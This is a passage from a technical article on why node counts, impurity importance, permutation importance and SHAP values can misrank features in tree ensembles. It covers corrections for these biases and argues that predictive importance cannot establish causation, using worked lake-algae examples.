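The number of splits on u in this example is about

splits on u = 2 × n × e × (1 − e)

where n is the number of cases and e is the share of cases in which b is wrong. Neither quantity describes u. With 10,000 cases, the tree would split on u about 1,800 times and on b still only once. If b were right 99% of the time, the count for u would drop to about 20, which is still 20 times the count for b.

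The count also depends on how far the researcher lets the tree grow. If the tree stops after one level, b accounts for the only split, and if it stops after two, b accounts for one of three. The problem remains in boosted trees, even though they are usually small. With LightGBM's default limit of 31 leaves, a tree that first splits on b can have up to 29 more splits, all of which must use u.

Node counts can mislead even when every feature matters, because they depend on the shape of an effect as well as its size. If algal mass differs by a fixed amount between lakes with and without a dam, one split captures the whole effect. A straight-line rise in algal mass with phosphorus takes many more splits, because a tree can only approximate a line with steps. If phosphorus levels are evenly spread, k equal steps leave 1/k² of the variance unexplained, so nine splits (ten steps) leave 1% and 99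 splits leave 0.01%. Two effects that account for the same amount of variance can therefore have counts of 1 and 99, and an ecologist could mistake the gradual effect for the stronger one.

A node also counts as one split whether it divides 1,000 cases or two. In a tree whose branches all have the same length, the lowest level has more nodes than all the levels above it combined. A node count therefore mostly describes the bottom of the tree, where the groups are small and noise is easiest to fit. In the tree for b and u, most of the exceptions stand alone in the line, so the tree usually makes two cuts to isolate a single case.

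Weighting each node by the number of cases that pass through it, roughly as XGBoost's "total_cover" score does, would still rank b below u, because every case passes through one node that splits on b and at least one, usually several, that split on u.

### Why impurity importance shares the bias

Impurity importance ranked b first only because b was so accurate. If b matched the outcome 80% of the time, its split would reduce impurity by 0.18 and the splits on u would reduce it by the remaining 0.32, the exact reverse of the figures in the table. The two features tie when b is right about 85% of the time, so in a fully grown tree, a binary feature that is right about 83% of the time ranks below pure noise.

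Part of the reason is how the algorithm searches for splits. As *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) points out, a feature with more thresholds has more chances to produce a large apparent decrease in impurity. A binary feature has one possible threshold, while a numeric feature with 1,000 distinct values has 999. An unordered feature with K categories has 2^(K−1) − 1 possible splits into two groups, which is 7 for four categories and 524,287 for twenty.

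Statisticians call this problem multiple testing. If each cut had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, and the cuts were independent, a feature with seven cuts would have a 30% chance of looking good at least once. Real cuts overlap, so the true figure is lower, but features with more cuts still have an advantage. Adler and Painsky (2021), in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, give the extreme example of an ID column, which has a separate category for each case. It beats any real feature because it can sort the training cases perfectly. They also found that boosting packages can predict very well and still give biased importance scores.

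In the best-known demonstration for random forests, *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues simulated 120 cases with a binary outcome and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first simulation, none of the features was related to the outcome, so a fair score should have treated them alike. Over 1,000 runs, the node counts differed substantially and favored features with more categories, and impurity importance was even more biased.

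In the second simulation, the binary feature predicted the outcome correctly up to 70% of the time, and the other four features were still noise. Neither node counts nor impurity importance could identify the useful feature, and its impurity importance was only slightly higher than when it had been noise. This agrees with the calculation for b and u, since b would account for only 0.08 of the 0.50 impurity at 70% accuracy.

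Permutation importance did better. Noise features correctly scored about zero on average, but the scores of features with many categories varied so much that one of them could rank first by chance. The useful feature ranked first in 93% of runs when it was right 70% of the time. When it was right 55% of the time, it ranked first in 19% of runs, close to the 20% expected from picking one of the five features at random.

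The bias also hurt predictions. In the 70% simulation, the forest misclassified 40% of test cases, while a rule using only the binary feature would misclassify 30%.

Strobl and colleagues traced part of the bias to bootstrap sampling. Bootstrap samples repeat some cases, which exaggerates any chance association in the original data, especially for features with many categories. In their experiments, trees trained on bootstrap samples favored those features even when the trees used an unbiased test to choose features.

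Larger samples don't remove the problem. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, ran a similar simulation with 1,000 cases and found that all five noise features still had positive impurity importance. When they gradually strengthened the binary feature's effect, it ranked first only after it matched a binary outcome more than about 60% of the time, or accounted for about 8% of the variance in a numerical outcome. These thresholds are well below the 85% for b because Zhou and Hooker limited their trees to five levels, which reduces how much noise the trees can fit.

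Zhou and Hooker compare the bias to overfitting. The algorithm uses the same cases to choose a split and to measure how much the split helped, so the measurement is too favorable. In *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023) proved that in boosted trees without the penalty λ, the gain of a split on the training data is never negative, even when the feature is noise and the cut is random. Chance gains accumulate because there are no losses to cancel them.

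In one simulation, two noise features, one continuous and one with six categories, both had higher total gain than the only predictive feature, which was binary. This was a severe test, because the binary feature accounted for only about 0.25% of the variance in the outcome, and few scientists would base a claim about a mechanism on an effect that weak.

The bias also appears in ordinary data. In *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018) added a column of random numbers to data on New York apartment listings and trained a forest to predict how much interest each listing would attract. Impurity importance ranked the random column above the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which take only a few distinct values, while permutation importance ranked it last. When they predicted rents instead, both scores ranked it last, so impurity importance can rank a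 random column sensibly in one model and still misrank it in another.

Impurity importance can favor some features over others even when they all have the same number of possible cuts. Genetic features, for example, often record how many copies of a variant a person carries, so their values are all zero, one or two. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, note that impurity importance still favors variants whose less common form is relatively frequent. This may be because the small groups deep in a tree soon contain no copies of a rare form, so the feature can't split them.

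### The continuous feature is credited with the noise

Until recently, most of the evidence for the bias came from simulations. *Just Add Noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) proves several results about data with both continuous and categorical features.

When no feature is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous feature approaches one as the number of cases n grows. This is because a continuous feature has more possible cuts in a larger sample, so n times its best decrease in impurity grows without limit. The same quantity stays bounded for a categorical feature, which has a fixed number of possible cuts. If the trees also have limited depth, and every node they split contains at least a fixed share of the cases, collecting more data makes the bias worse, and the continuous features' share of the impurity importance approaches 100%.

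Their main theorem for features that do matter assumes that

Y = f(X) + g(Z) + ε

where X is continuous, Z is binary, ε is noise with variance σ², and the three are independent. It also assumes that a split on Z removes more variance than the best single cut on X. In fully grown trees, as n grows,

impurity importance of Z → variance of g(Z)

impurity importance of X → variance of f(X) + σ²

X gets credit for its own effect plus all the noise, for the same reason as in the earlier example with b and u. A fully grown tree removes all the variance in Y. It splits on Z first, which removes the variance due to Z and leaves Z constant on each side, so only splits on X can remove the rest, including the noise. In the earlier example, u has no effect of its own, so its 36% is all noise.

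Li and Melikechi illustrate the theorem with the model Y = X + Z + ε, in which all three terms have a variance of 1. The features X and Z are equally important by design. The best single cut on X removes 2/π of variance, or about 0.64, and the split on Z removes 1, so the theorem applies. Of the total variance of 3, Z gets 1 and X gets 2. Over 200 simulated trials, the normalized scores duly approached 1/3 and 2/3. (They approached 1/2 each after the pair applied the correction in their title, a little noise added to Z.)

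A scientist who saw those scores would conclude that X matters twice as much as Z. The ratio also depends on how noisy the outcome is. If the noise had a variance of 4, X would get five-sixths of the importance even though neither effect had changed. Measuring the outcome with a less precise instrument would therefore make the continuous feature look more important.

The theorem leaves out the bootstrap samples and random feature subsets that real forests use, and it covers only one feature of each kind. Li and Melikechi ran simulations to see whether the bias persists without those simplifications. They generated 200 cases with 25 continuous and 25 binary features, of which five of each kind affected the outcome. Random forests regularly ranked every continuous feature above every binary one, so 20 irrelevant features came ahead of five relevant ones. XGBoost ranked the features better than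 the forest in all four versions of the simulation, and adding noise to the binary features changed its rankings little. The size of the bias therefore depends on the algorithm and its settings.

Li and Melikechi also added a shuffled copy of every feature to seven public data sets. A shuffled copy has the same values as the original but no real connection with the outcome. They then selected features with a procedure that aims to keep false discoveries to about 10%. One of the data sets describes whether chemicals biodegrade and has 19 continuous features. On that data set, using impurity importance from a random forest, the procedure accepted an average of 14.7 shuffled copies, all of them continuous.

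The project began when Li and Melikechi were predicting whether 306 patients with bladder cancer would survive for 18 months. They used 423 continuous measurements of microRNA (small molecules that regulate genes), the patient's age and the stage of the cancer. Doctors have long used stage to judge a patient's outlook, but it has only three levels in these data. Over 50 runs of a random forest, stage had a median rank of 36th among the 425 features, but it ranked first with added noise.

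This is suggestive, but nobody knows the correct rank for stage in these data. A forest that chooses features by statistical tests, an older remedy for the bias, ranked stage about 40th. Some of the microRNA measurements may also carry the same information as stage.

### A feature can matter more and score less

Node counts can mislead even when the claim is only that they describe the model, which is the weakest of the three claims people base on a ranking. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small trees that predict a patient's risk from fever and cough.

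Model A predicts a risk of 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so it predicts 90 for both symptoms and 10 for a cough alone. Model B relies more on cough than Model A does.

Model A's tree splits on fever first and then on cough in both branches. The cough split among patients without fever comes from tiny differences in risk, which Lundberg and colleagues rounded away. Cough matters more in Model B, so its tree splits on cough first and then on fever in both branches. As a result, the number of cough nodes falls from two to one.

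Its gain falls too. In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, Lundberg and Lee measure gain as the reduction in mean squared error. They assume that the four combinations of symptoms are equally common and that the training data match the predictions exactly.

In Model A, the four risks are 0, 0, 0 and 80, with a variance of 1,200. Splitting on fever gives one group with risks of 0 and 0 and another with risks of 0 and 80, which removes 400 of the variance. The cough splits remove the other 800. In Model B, the risks are 0, 0, 10 and 90, with a variance of 1,425. Splitting on cough removes 625, and the fever splits remove the other 800.

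| Score | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

Lundberg and colleagues call a feature's importance score inconsistent if it can fall when a model relies more on that feature. Node counts and gain are both inconsistent. In the fever and cough example, SHAP values and permutation importance correctly raise cough's score and leave fever's unchanged when the model relies more on cough.

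Even in the original Model A, fever and cough have identical roles in the predictions, yet cough has twice the gain because the tree splits on it second. High risk requires both symptoms, so the first split can remove only part of the variance, and the feature used second gets credit for the rest. The feature at the top of a tree is therefore not necessarily the most important one, although it is commonly treated that way.

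These are single trees, and averaging over a forest can help. Suppose a forest considers one randomly chosen feature at each node, so that half its trees start with fever and half with cough. In Model A, the average gain is 600 for each symptom. In Model B, it is 600 for fever and 825 for cough, which ranks them correctly. SHAP values are consistent for a similar reason, since they also average over different orders of the features. Node counts, however, would still miss the change, because both symptoms would average 1.5 splits in both models.

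Boosting libraries normally consider every feature at every node, so their trees would keep splitting on cough first in Model B. The example shows that a ranking by gain can be wrong about the model itself, but not how often that happens in practice.

### What node counts are still good for

A node count accurately describes a model's structure. If a feature has a count of zero, changing it cannot change any prediction. If it has only one or two splits in the whole ensemble, a researcher can read off their thresholds. A high count shows that the model divides the feature's range finely, which is useful to know before drawing a curve of the feature's effect or simplifying the model.

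Split counts are also more informative when read alongside another importance score. In the example with b and u, a researcher who saw 180 splits on a feature with zero permutation importance would have good reason to suspect that the tree was fitting noise, and could try limiting the tree's depth or removing the feature.

Comparisons between similar features are safer too. If two continuous features have the same distribution, neither has an advantage in the search for splits, so if both are noise, their counts will be equal on average. If the features do have effects, a difference in counts can still reflect the shape of those effects.

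*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a more specialized use of counting. When two features are strongly correlated, a small change in the training data may reverse their order in the ranking. The paper proposes a quick check that compares the share of trees in which each feature appears and flags the order as unstable if the two shares are statistically indistinguishable. On small, clean data sets, 94 to 100% of the flagged pairs were in fact unstable. On data sets with many features, where each feature has few splits, the figure dropped to 48 to 67%, and the paper recommends following up with a fuller test.

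## Can a better importance score solve the problem?

Node counts and impurity importance inflate the scores of features with many possible cuts. Statisticians know why this happens and have devised corrections that remove most of the inflation. Correlated features are harder, because two sound scores can lead to opposite conclusions about them.

### Correcting for the number of cuts

Zhou and Hooker correct impurity importance without changing the trees, by measuring each split partly on out-of-bag cases, which had no part in choosing it. For a yes-or-no outcome, let p be the share of training cases at a node with outcome 1, and q the same share among the out-of-bag cases that reach the node. They replace the Gini impurity with

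mixed impurity = 1 − p × q − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

and then add up the decreases as before.

In the invented dataset, b matches the outcome in 90% of cases and u is a column of random numbers. The split on b produces the same 90/10 halves in new cases as in training, so the mixed impurity drops from 0.5 to 0.18 and b keeps its score of 0.32. The tree then makes about 180 splits on u, until every leaf is pure. New cases land in those leaves at random, so each leaf still receives a 90/10 mix. Leaves whose prediction matches b hold 90% of the training cases and have a mixed impurity of 0.1. The others hold 10% and have a mixed impurity of 0.9. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, the same as before the splits on u, so the score for u falls from 0.18 to zero.

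When the outcome is a number, scoring features only on out-of-bag cases would over-correct and give noise features negative scores, because the average in a tiny leaf fits new cases worse than the average in its parent node. Zhou and Hooker add the training decrease to the out-of-bag decrease and prove that the two cancel on average for a noise feature.

One test of the corrected score used 1,000 simulated cases with ten features. Only one feature, which was binary, was informative, and it moved the chance of the outcome from 45% to 55%. With trees ten levels deep, ordinary impurity importance ranked this feature last in all 100 runs, while the corrected score gave it an average rank of 1.7. In census data on incomes, ordinary impurity importance ranked an added column of random numbers third, but the column's corrected score was close to zero.

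Conditional inference forests instead change how the trees choose splits. At each node, the algorithm first tests the features for a statistical association with the outcome, picks the one with the strongest evidence, and then looks for a cut on it, so having 999 possible cuts no longer helps a feature get chosen. If no association is strong enough, the branch stops growing. In Zhou and Hooker's test, these forests gave the informative feature an average rank of 1.9. The method is slow because it runs permutation tests at every split, and Li and Melikechi call the computation prohibitive even for a moderate number of features.

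Li and Melikechi's own correction changes only the data. They code each category as a whole number and add a separate random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to every entry. This turns a column of zeros and ones into a column of distinct values, with as many possible cuts as any continuous feature. The categories stay far apart, so no information is lost, and any software can train on the result. The noise can be added once before training or redrawn for each tree.

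They compared the methods on their simulated data with equal numbers of continuous and binary features. The measure was the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature outscores a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A random ranking would score 0.5. The figures below are for linear effects:

| Method | AUC, independent features | AUC, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
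| Random forest, impurity importance | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Random forest, noise added once | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Random forest, fresh noise for each tree | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Random forest, out-of-bag impurity score | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost, noise added once | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Li and Melikechi recommend adding the noise once, because drawing new noise for each tree helps little and requires changing the training code. The added noise left prediction errors essentially unchanged on 51 public datasets.

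Adding noise removes the bias because every feature then has the same chance of gaining importance when the trees fit noise, which they still do as much as before. With noise added to b, the tree would use b and u about equally to isolate the exceptions, so each would get about half of the 0.18. The scores would be roughly 0.41 for b and 0.09 for u. The order is right, but u still scores above zero, so a positive score alone is no evidence that a feature matters. A researcher needs to compare it with a baseline, such as the scores of shuffled copies of the features. In Li and Melikechi's seven public datasets, their selection procedure accepted at most 0.2 such copies on average once they had added the noise.

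Corrections that perform similarly in simulations can still give different results on real data. In the bladder-cancer study, cancer stage had a median rank of 2.5 under the out-of-bag score, close to its first place with added noise but far from its rank in the conditional inference forest.

Every method in the table also does worse when the features are correlated. In that simulation, each binary feature had a continuous partner with a correlation of about 0.7, and an irrelevant partner could substitute for a relevant feature. None of the corrections addresses this. Zhou and Hooker's proof, for example, covers only features that are unrelated to the outcome in every region a tree could form, which excludes a feature correlated with a real cause.

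### Two copies of one feature

Suppose two laboratories measure phosphorus in the same bottles of lake water and get identical results, so the data contain two identical columns, x1 and x2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the outcome y equal x1, let both columns have a variance of 1, and let the loss be squared error.

If the model uses only x1, shuffling that column replaces each value with an unrelated one from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such values is twice the variance, so x1 has a permutation importance of 2. If the model averages the two columns, shuffling x1 moves each prediction only half as far. The squared error is a quarter as large, and each column scores 0.5. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the general rule for a linear model fitted by least squares:

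permutation importance = 2 × coefficient² × variance of the feature

Refit importance gives a different result because it retrains the model after removing a column. A model trained without x1 can use x2, and vice versa, so removing either column alone doesn't raise the loss. Removing both raises it by 1, because the model can then only predict the average.

| Procedure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle; the model uses only x1 | 2 | 0 |
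| Shuffle; the model averages both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delete the column and refit | 0 | 0 |
| Delete both columns and refit | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair |

The dilution gets worse with more copies. A model that averages ten copies gives each a coefficient of 0.1 and a permutation importance of 0.02. An unrelated feature with a tenth of phosphorus's effect would score the same.

All of these numbers are correct, because they measure different things. Permutation importance measures how much the current model's predictions would suffer if one laboratory started sending in scrambled results. Refit importance shows that the environment agency would lose nothing if it stopped paying that laboratory. Deleting both columns shows how much the phosphorus measurements contribute altogether. A refit importance of zero therefore doesn't mean that phosphorus has nothing to do with algae.

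The choice of score matters in real data too. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high on standard out-of-bag permutation importance but low when they shuffled its column and retrained the forest. Season, month and hour probably carry much of the same information. A researcher using the standard ranking to choose a few features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked above temperature after retraining.

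### Shuffling creates impossible cases

Exact copies of a feature dilute its permutation importance, but correlation between features can also inflate it. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, point out that shuffling one column breaks its relationship with all the others. In a medical dataset that records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column would create records of pregnant men. The model was not trained on any such records, so its predictions for them are unreliable.

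When shuffling creates combinations of features that are absent from the training data, a random forest's predictions can depend on a feature that has no effect. Suppose algae respond to water temperature but not to air temperature, and the two are closely correlated. The training data contain cold lakes under cold air and warm lakes under warm air. Shuffling air temperature puts some cold lakes under warm air. Trees that split on water temperature group these with the cold lakes, but trees that split on air temperature group them with the warm ones. The forest's average prediction therefore changes, and air temperature gets a positive importance score.

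Hooker and colleagues showed the inflation with 2,000 simulated cases and ten features. Five features had equal effects, and two of these were correlated at 0.9. Permutation importance from a random forest ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. The same score from a linear regression ranked the features correctly, because a straight line extends sensibly into regions without data. In a second simulation, more data reduced the inflation, but it persisted at high correlations even with 5,000 cases.

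They separate the forest's bad guesses about impossible cases, which are plainly an error, from a choice that no method can avoid. Even if a researcher knew the true formula for y, shuffling would still treat each feature as something that can change while the rest stay fixed. Whether that makes sense depends on the application.

Hooker and colleagues propose two ways to avoid impossible cases. The first replaces a feature's values with new ones that are plausible given the other features, so that a cold lake gets a cold day's air temperature. The second retrains the model without the feature or with a scrambled version of it. The researchers consider doing both together "essentially the gold standard." Each method requires an extra model, the first of the feature and the second of the outcome, which is why the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "there is no free variable importance."

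The remedies also change the question. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that they all measure nearly the same thing:

2 × coefficient² × the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict

(Deleting the column gives half this value.) If two features have a correlation of 0.9, each explains 81% of the other's variance, so each keeps only 19% of the score it would have if the two were uncorrelated. This avoids the extrapolation, but a feature with a large effect can now rank low because it is strongly correlated with another. Hooker and Mentch recommend deleting correlated features in pairs and retraining, because scores for single features don't measure the pair's combined importance.

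Retraining also has a flaw. Hooker and colleagues cite work showing that replacing a feature with noise can substantially improve a model's accuracy when the outcome is very noisy.

### Checking for extrapolation

Retraining a model for every feature takes time, so it would help to know when ordinary permutation importance is good enough. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose a test for random forests. A tree predicts a case from the training cases in the same leaf. If they look nothing like that case, the tree is extrapolating.

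The researcher adds a baseline column of independent random numbers and trains the forest. Next, they shuffle one feature and measure the average distance between each altered case and the training cases that share its leaves. They then do the same for the baseline column. If shuffling the feature produces clearly larger distances than shuffling the baseline, the p-value is small and the feature's permutation importance is suspect.

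In simulations with eight features, two of them correlated at 0.75, the test gave p-values of about 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the correlated pair and median p-values above 0.5 for the independent features. It also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same angle, which a table of correlations would have missed because the two are uncorrelated but completely dependent. Another simulation had six features in two correlated groups and two independent features. Permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while conditional permutation importance, which keeps the altered values plausible, ranked them first.

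In that last comparison, Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the correct answer, but conditional scores are lower for any feature that other features can predict. Some of the gap between the two rankings therefore comes from the scores measuring different things. The test itself is safer to interpret because it measures distance from the training data directly.

It fails when there are many features, because the distances between cases all become similar. With 50 to 150 cases, the p-values of dependent features rose as the number of features went from 10 to 250. For a prostate cancer dataset, Foote and Krizanc avoided this problem by compressing 630 genes into seven combinations, but the scores then applied to the combinations rather than to individual genes. A biologist who wants to know which gene to study would still have to look for it within a combination.

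### Removing the competition first

Refit importance gives two copies of phosphorus a score of zero each, which many scientists would find absurd. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each feature after deleting the others that correlate with it among cases with the same outcome. The score is the difference in accuracy between a forest trained with the feature and one trained without it.

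Their main example uses seven measurements of wheat kernels to tell three varieties apart. One measurement, compactness, is calculated from the area and perimeter. Its ordinary permutation importance is near zero because the forest already has both. After the correction, compactness gets a small positive score, and the scores for area, perimeter and groove length rise considerably. Kernel asymmetry doesn't correlate with the other measurements, and its score stays the same.

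Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method slightly overestimates importance, since deleting the correlated features also removes information that the scored feature never had. They judge the results by what people know about wheat, which is weak evidence because nobody knows the correct scores. The result also depends on how one groups the features. A second version of the method, which sorts them into separate clusters, left the groove's score unchanged because it put the groove and the kernel's length in a cluster without area or perimeter.

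A bigger problem for anyone looking for a mechanism is that the method raises the scores of proxies. Each of the two copies of phosphorus would score 1, as if the other did not exist, which is reasonable for copies. But suppose the ecologists add water temperature to their lake data. Bather counts then become partly redundant, and their refit importance drops. Removing correlated features before scoring would delete the temperature column and restore the importance of bather counts.

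### Do SHAP values escape?

SHAP values average a feature's contribution over all sets of the other features. This does not guarantee that they handle correlation well, because the model needs a value for every feature, including those outside the set, and there is more than one way to choose those values.

Interventional SHAP draws the missing values from a background sample, regardless of the known values. Conditional SHAP draws values that are plausible given the known ones. TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for tree ensembles, also has a path-dependent mode, which follows the tree and weights each branch by the share of training cases that took it. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes the path-dependent mode as roughly "true to the data" and the interventional mode as "true to the model."

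For the two copies of phosphorus, x1 and x2, the two versions of SHAP differ when the model uses only x1. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to x1, while conditional SHAP gives half to x2 because x2 contains the same information. If the model averages the columns, both versions split the credit equally.

Like shuffling, interventional SHAP feeds the model impossible combinations of feature values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default, and that it can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. Experts disagree about whether to use it or conditional SHAP. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and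 Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model on cases that never occur.

Conditional SHAP can also reward features that add nothing. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which X1 determines X2, X2 determines X3, and X3 determines the outcome, with some noise added at each step. Anyone who knows X3 gains nothing from the other two. Suppose that X1 and the noise at each step all have a variance of 1. On their own, X1, X2 and X3 can explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance, and together they still explain 3. Averaging over the six possible orders gives

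| Score | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of explained variance | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Loss in explained variance if removed and refitted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher choosing the fewest features to measure should use the second row, since X3 is enough. The first row shows which features carry information about the outcome, including information they share. Changing X1 would change the outcome, through X2 and X3, so a refit importance of zero does not show that a feature has no effect.

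### Equally accurate models can disagree

The scores discussed so far differ because the methods differ. Scores can also differ when a researcher uses one method on two models that predict equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

With two copies of phosphorus, x1 and x2, one training run may rely on x1 and the next on x2. An accurate ranking must then put x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are collinear (one is nearly a linear function of others), no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable between models, and complete (ordering every pair of features). The simplest response is to give up completeness and report a tie.

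Changing the type of SHAP value doesn't help if the features have equal effects. In one experiment in the paper, two features had effects that differed by 0.10. Their order flipped 48% of the time with marginal SHAP and 34% of the time with the interventional mode of the standard software. A random order would flip 50% of the time. When the difference in effects was large enough to make the order stable with one version, the order was stable with the other too.

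Another response is to train many models. Researchers can then score each model and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and score the combined model. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that scoring the combined model is usually better.

Their argument starts from refit importance, which is the difference between two losses. A trained model always loses somewhat more than the best possible model would, and the extra is its excess risk. The error in the estimated importance is therefore

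error = excess risk without the feature − excess risk with all features + sampling error

Averaging many scores reduces the sampling error but leaves the excess risks as they were. Averaging the predictions first gives a more accurate model, which reduces the excess risks themselves. For squared error, and leaving sampling error aside, Paillard and colleagues derive

error of the combined model's score = error of the averaged scores × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B]

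where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their predictions. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error to 55% of what averaging the scores would leave. With a correlation of 0.9, it would still be 91%. The gain comes from combining models that make different mistakes.

In simulations with 20 features, scoring the combined model gave more accurate values of refit importance and SAGE (the version of SHAP based on the model's performance), and better separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. The two approaches gave nearly the same results for conditional importance, because that score applies one model to both the original and the altered data, which cancels most of the model's excess risk.

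The team also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. From 2,922 proteins, they kept the 50 with the strongest individual associations and trained ten LightGBM models. The combined model had an R² of 0.62, against an average of 0.54 for the individual models. Both approaches gave high ranks to well-known markers of body fat, such as the hormone leptin. The combined model also gave clear scores to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins that biologists link to insulin and fat mass, whereas the error bars on their averaged scores mostly overlapped zero.

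Part of this gain may come from the choice of models. The ten had learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and depths from 5 to 30, so some were probably poor, and the gain might be smaller if each were tuned. Combining models also doesn't resolve a tie. If half of them use x1 and half use x2, the combined model uses both, and its refit importance for each is still zero. Combining makes the ranking more stable but adds no information about which column matters.

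### What a repaired score establishes

Suppose the lake ecologists correct for the number of cuts, score a combined model on lakes it wasn't trained on, delete correlated features in groups, and repeat the analysis on fresh samples. If deleting phosphorus and retraining still makes predictions clearly worse, they have learned that phosphorus measurements carry information about blooms that the remaining columns lack, at least in lakes sampled in the same way. This is a finding about the data as well as about one forest, and it would justify the cost of measuring phosphorus.

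The Laboratory 2 column, the shortcut that residents' complaints created, would also pass the same analysis. The column has only two values, so ordinary impurity importance may have underrated it, and adding noise would move it up. No other column records the complaints, so deleting this column would make predictions worse. Its association with blooms is strong enough to appear in every sample and every model. The repairs measure an association more accurately, but they can't show whether it would hold if the agency changed how it assigns laboratories.

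## Why predictive importance does not identify a cause

Software computes an importance score from a table of features and outcomes and, usually, a model fitted to that table. If two causal arrangements produce the same table, the scores will also be the same, apart from chance variation in training. That is why the Laboratory 2 column passed every repaired test. A better formula cannot help, because the table does not show which arrangement produced it.

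### Three causal histories, one table

Suppose half the lakes in a very large survey bloom, and a single yes-or-no feature matches the outcome in 90% of them (the numbers are invented):

| | Bloom | No bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Feature = 1 | 45% | 5% |
| Feature = 0 | 5% | 45% |

At least three histories could have produced this table:

- The feature records whether a farm drains into the lake, which is true of half the lakes. Runoff makes a bloom 90% likely, and lakes without runoff have a 10% chance.
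- The feature records whether anyone found dead fish. Half the lakes bloom for unrelated reasons. Blooms use up oxygen, so dead fish turn up at 90% of the blooming lakes and 10% of the others.
- The feature records whether Laboratory 2 analyzed the sample. This time the agency assigns laboratories by district. Laboratory 2 serves the farming district, where 90% of lakes bloom, and Laboratory 1 serves the hills, where 10% do.

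In each case, a tree splits once on the feature. The node count is 1, the impurity importance is 0.32, and the mean absolute SHAP value of the predicted probability is 0.40. Permutation and refit importance are both 0.40 because accuracy drops from 90% to 50%. The scores are the same whether the feature causes blooms, results from them, or records who tested the water.

The histories differ only in what happens when someone changes the feature. If the farms close their drains, blooms fall from 50% of lakes to 10%. If volunteers remove the dead fish, or the agency sends every sample to Laboratory 1, half the lakes still bloom. Statisticians write the observed rate as P(bloom | feature = 0) and the rate after intervention as P(bloom | do(feature = 0)). The observed rate is 10% in all three histories, but the rate after intervention is 10% for the farms and 50% for the fish and the laboratory.

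Surveying more lakes would only give more precise estimates of the same four percentages. Vowels (2022) explains in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* that measuring more variables can help somewhat. If A affects C only through B, or if B causes both A and C, then A and C are related overall but unrelated among cases with the same value of B. If A and C are separate causes of B, they are unrelated overall but related among such cases. Causal discovery methods use these patterns to rule out some causal structures, and Vowels recommends them for exploring data. But these methods rest on their own assumptions and can't distinguish structures that produce the same pattern.

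A ranking can still help chemists choose an experiment, even though the score itself can't show why the top feature predicts.

### What a dominant feature can be

A high score may not even mean that the feature predicts anything. *Do machine learning models really encode cross-cultural lifestyle-health differences?* reanalyzes health data from two university cohorts, in India and Japan. An earlier analysis had used the impurity importance of sleep duration as its main evidence for a Japanese "psychosocial phenotype." In the reanalysis, sleep duration had an impurity importance of 0.22 for stress in the Japanese group, but its permutation importance on held-out cases was −0.004. (The Japanese test set had only 14 people, so this is weak evidence that sleep is useless, but there was certainly no sign that it helped.)

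If the feature does predict new cases, there are at least five explanations:

| What the feature is | Example | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Phosphorus | Blooms become rarer when a town removes phosphorus and changes nothing else |
| Proxy | Bather count | Its importance drops once the data include water temperature |
| Consequence of the outcome | Dead fish | It changes after the bloom begins, and earlier readings predict poorly |
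| Leaked answer | Days that a bloom warning stayed up | Accuracy is implausibly high, and nobody could know the value at the time of the prediction |
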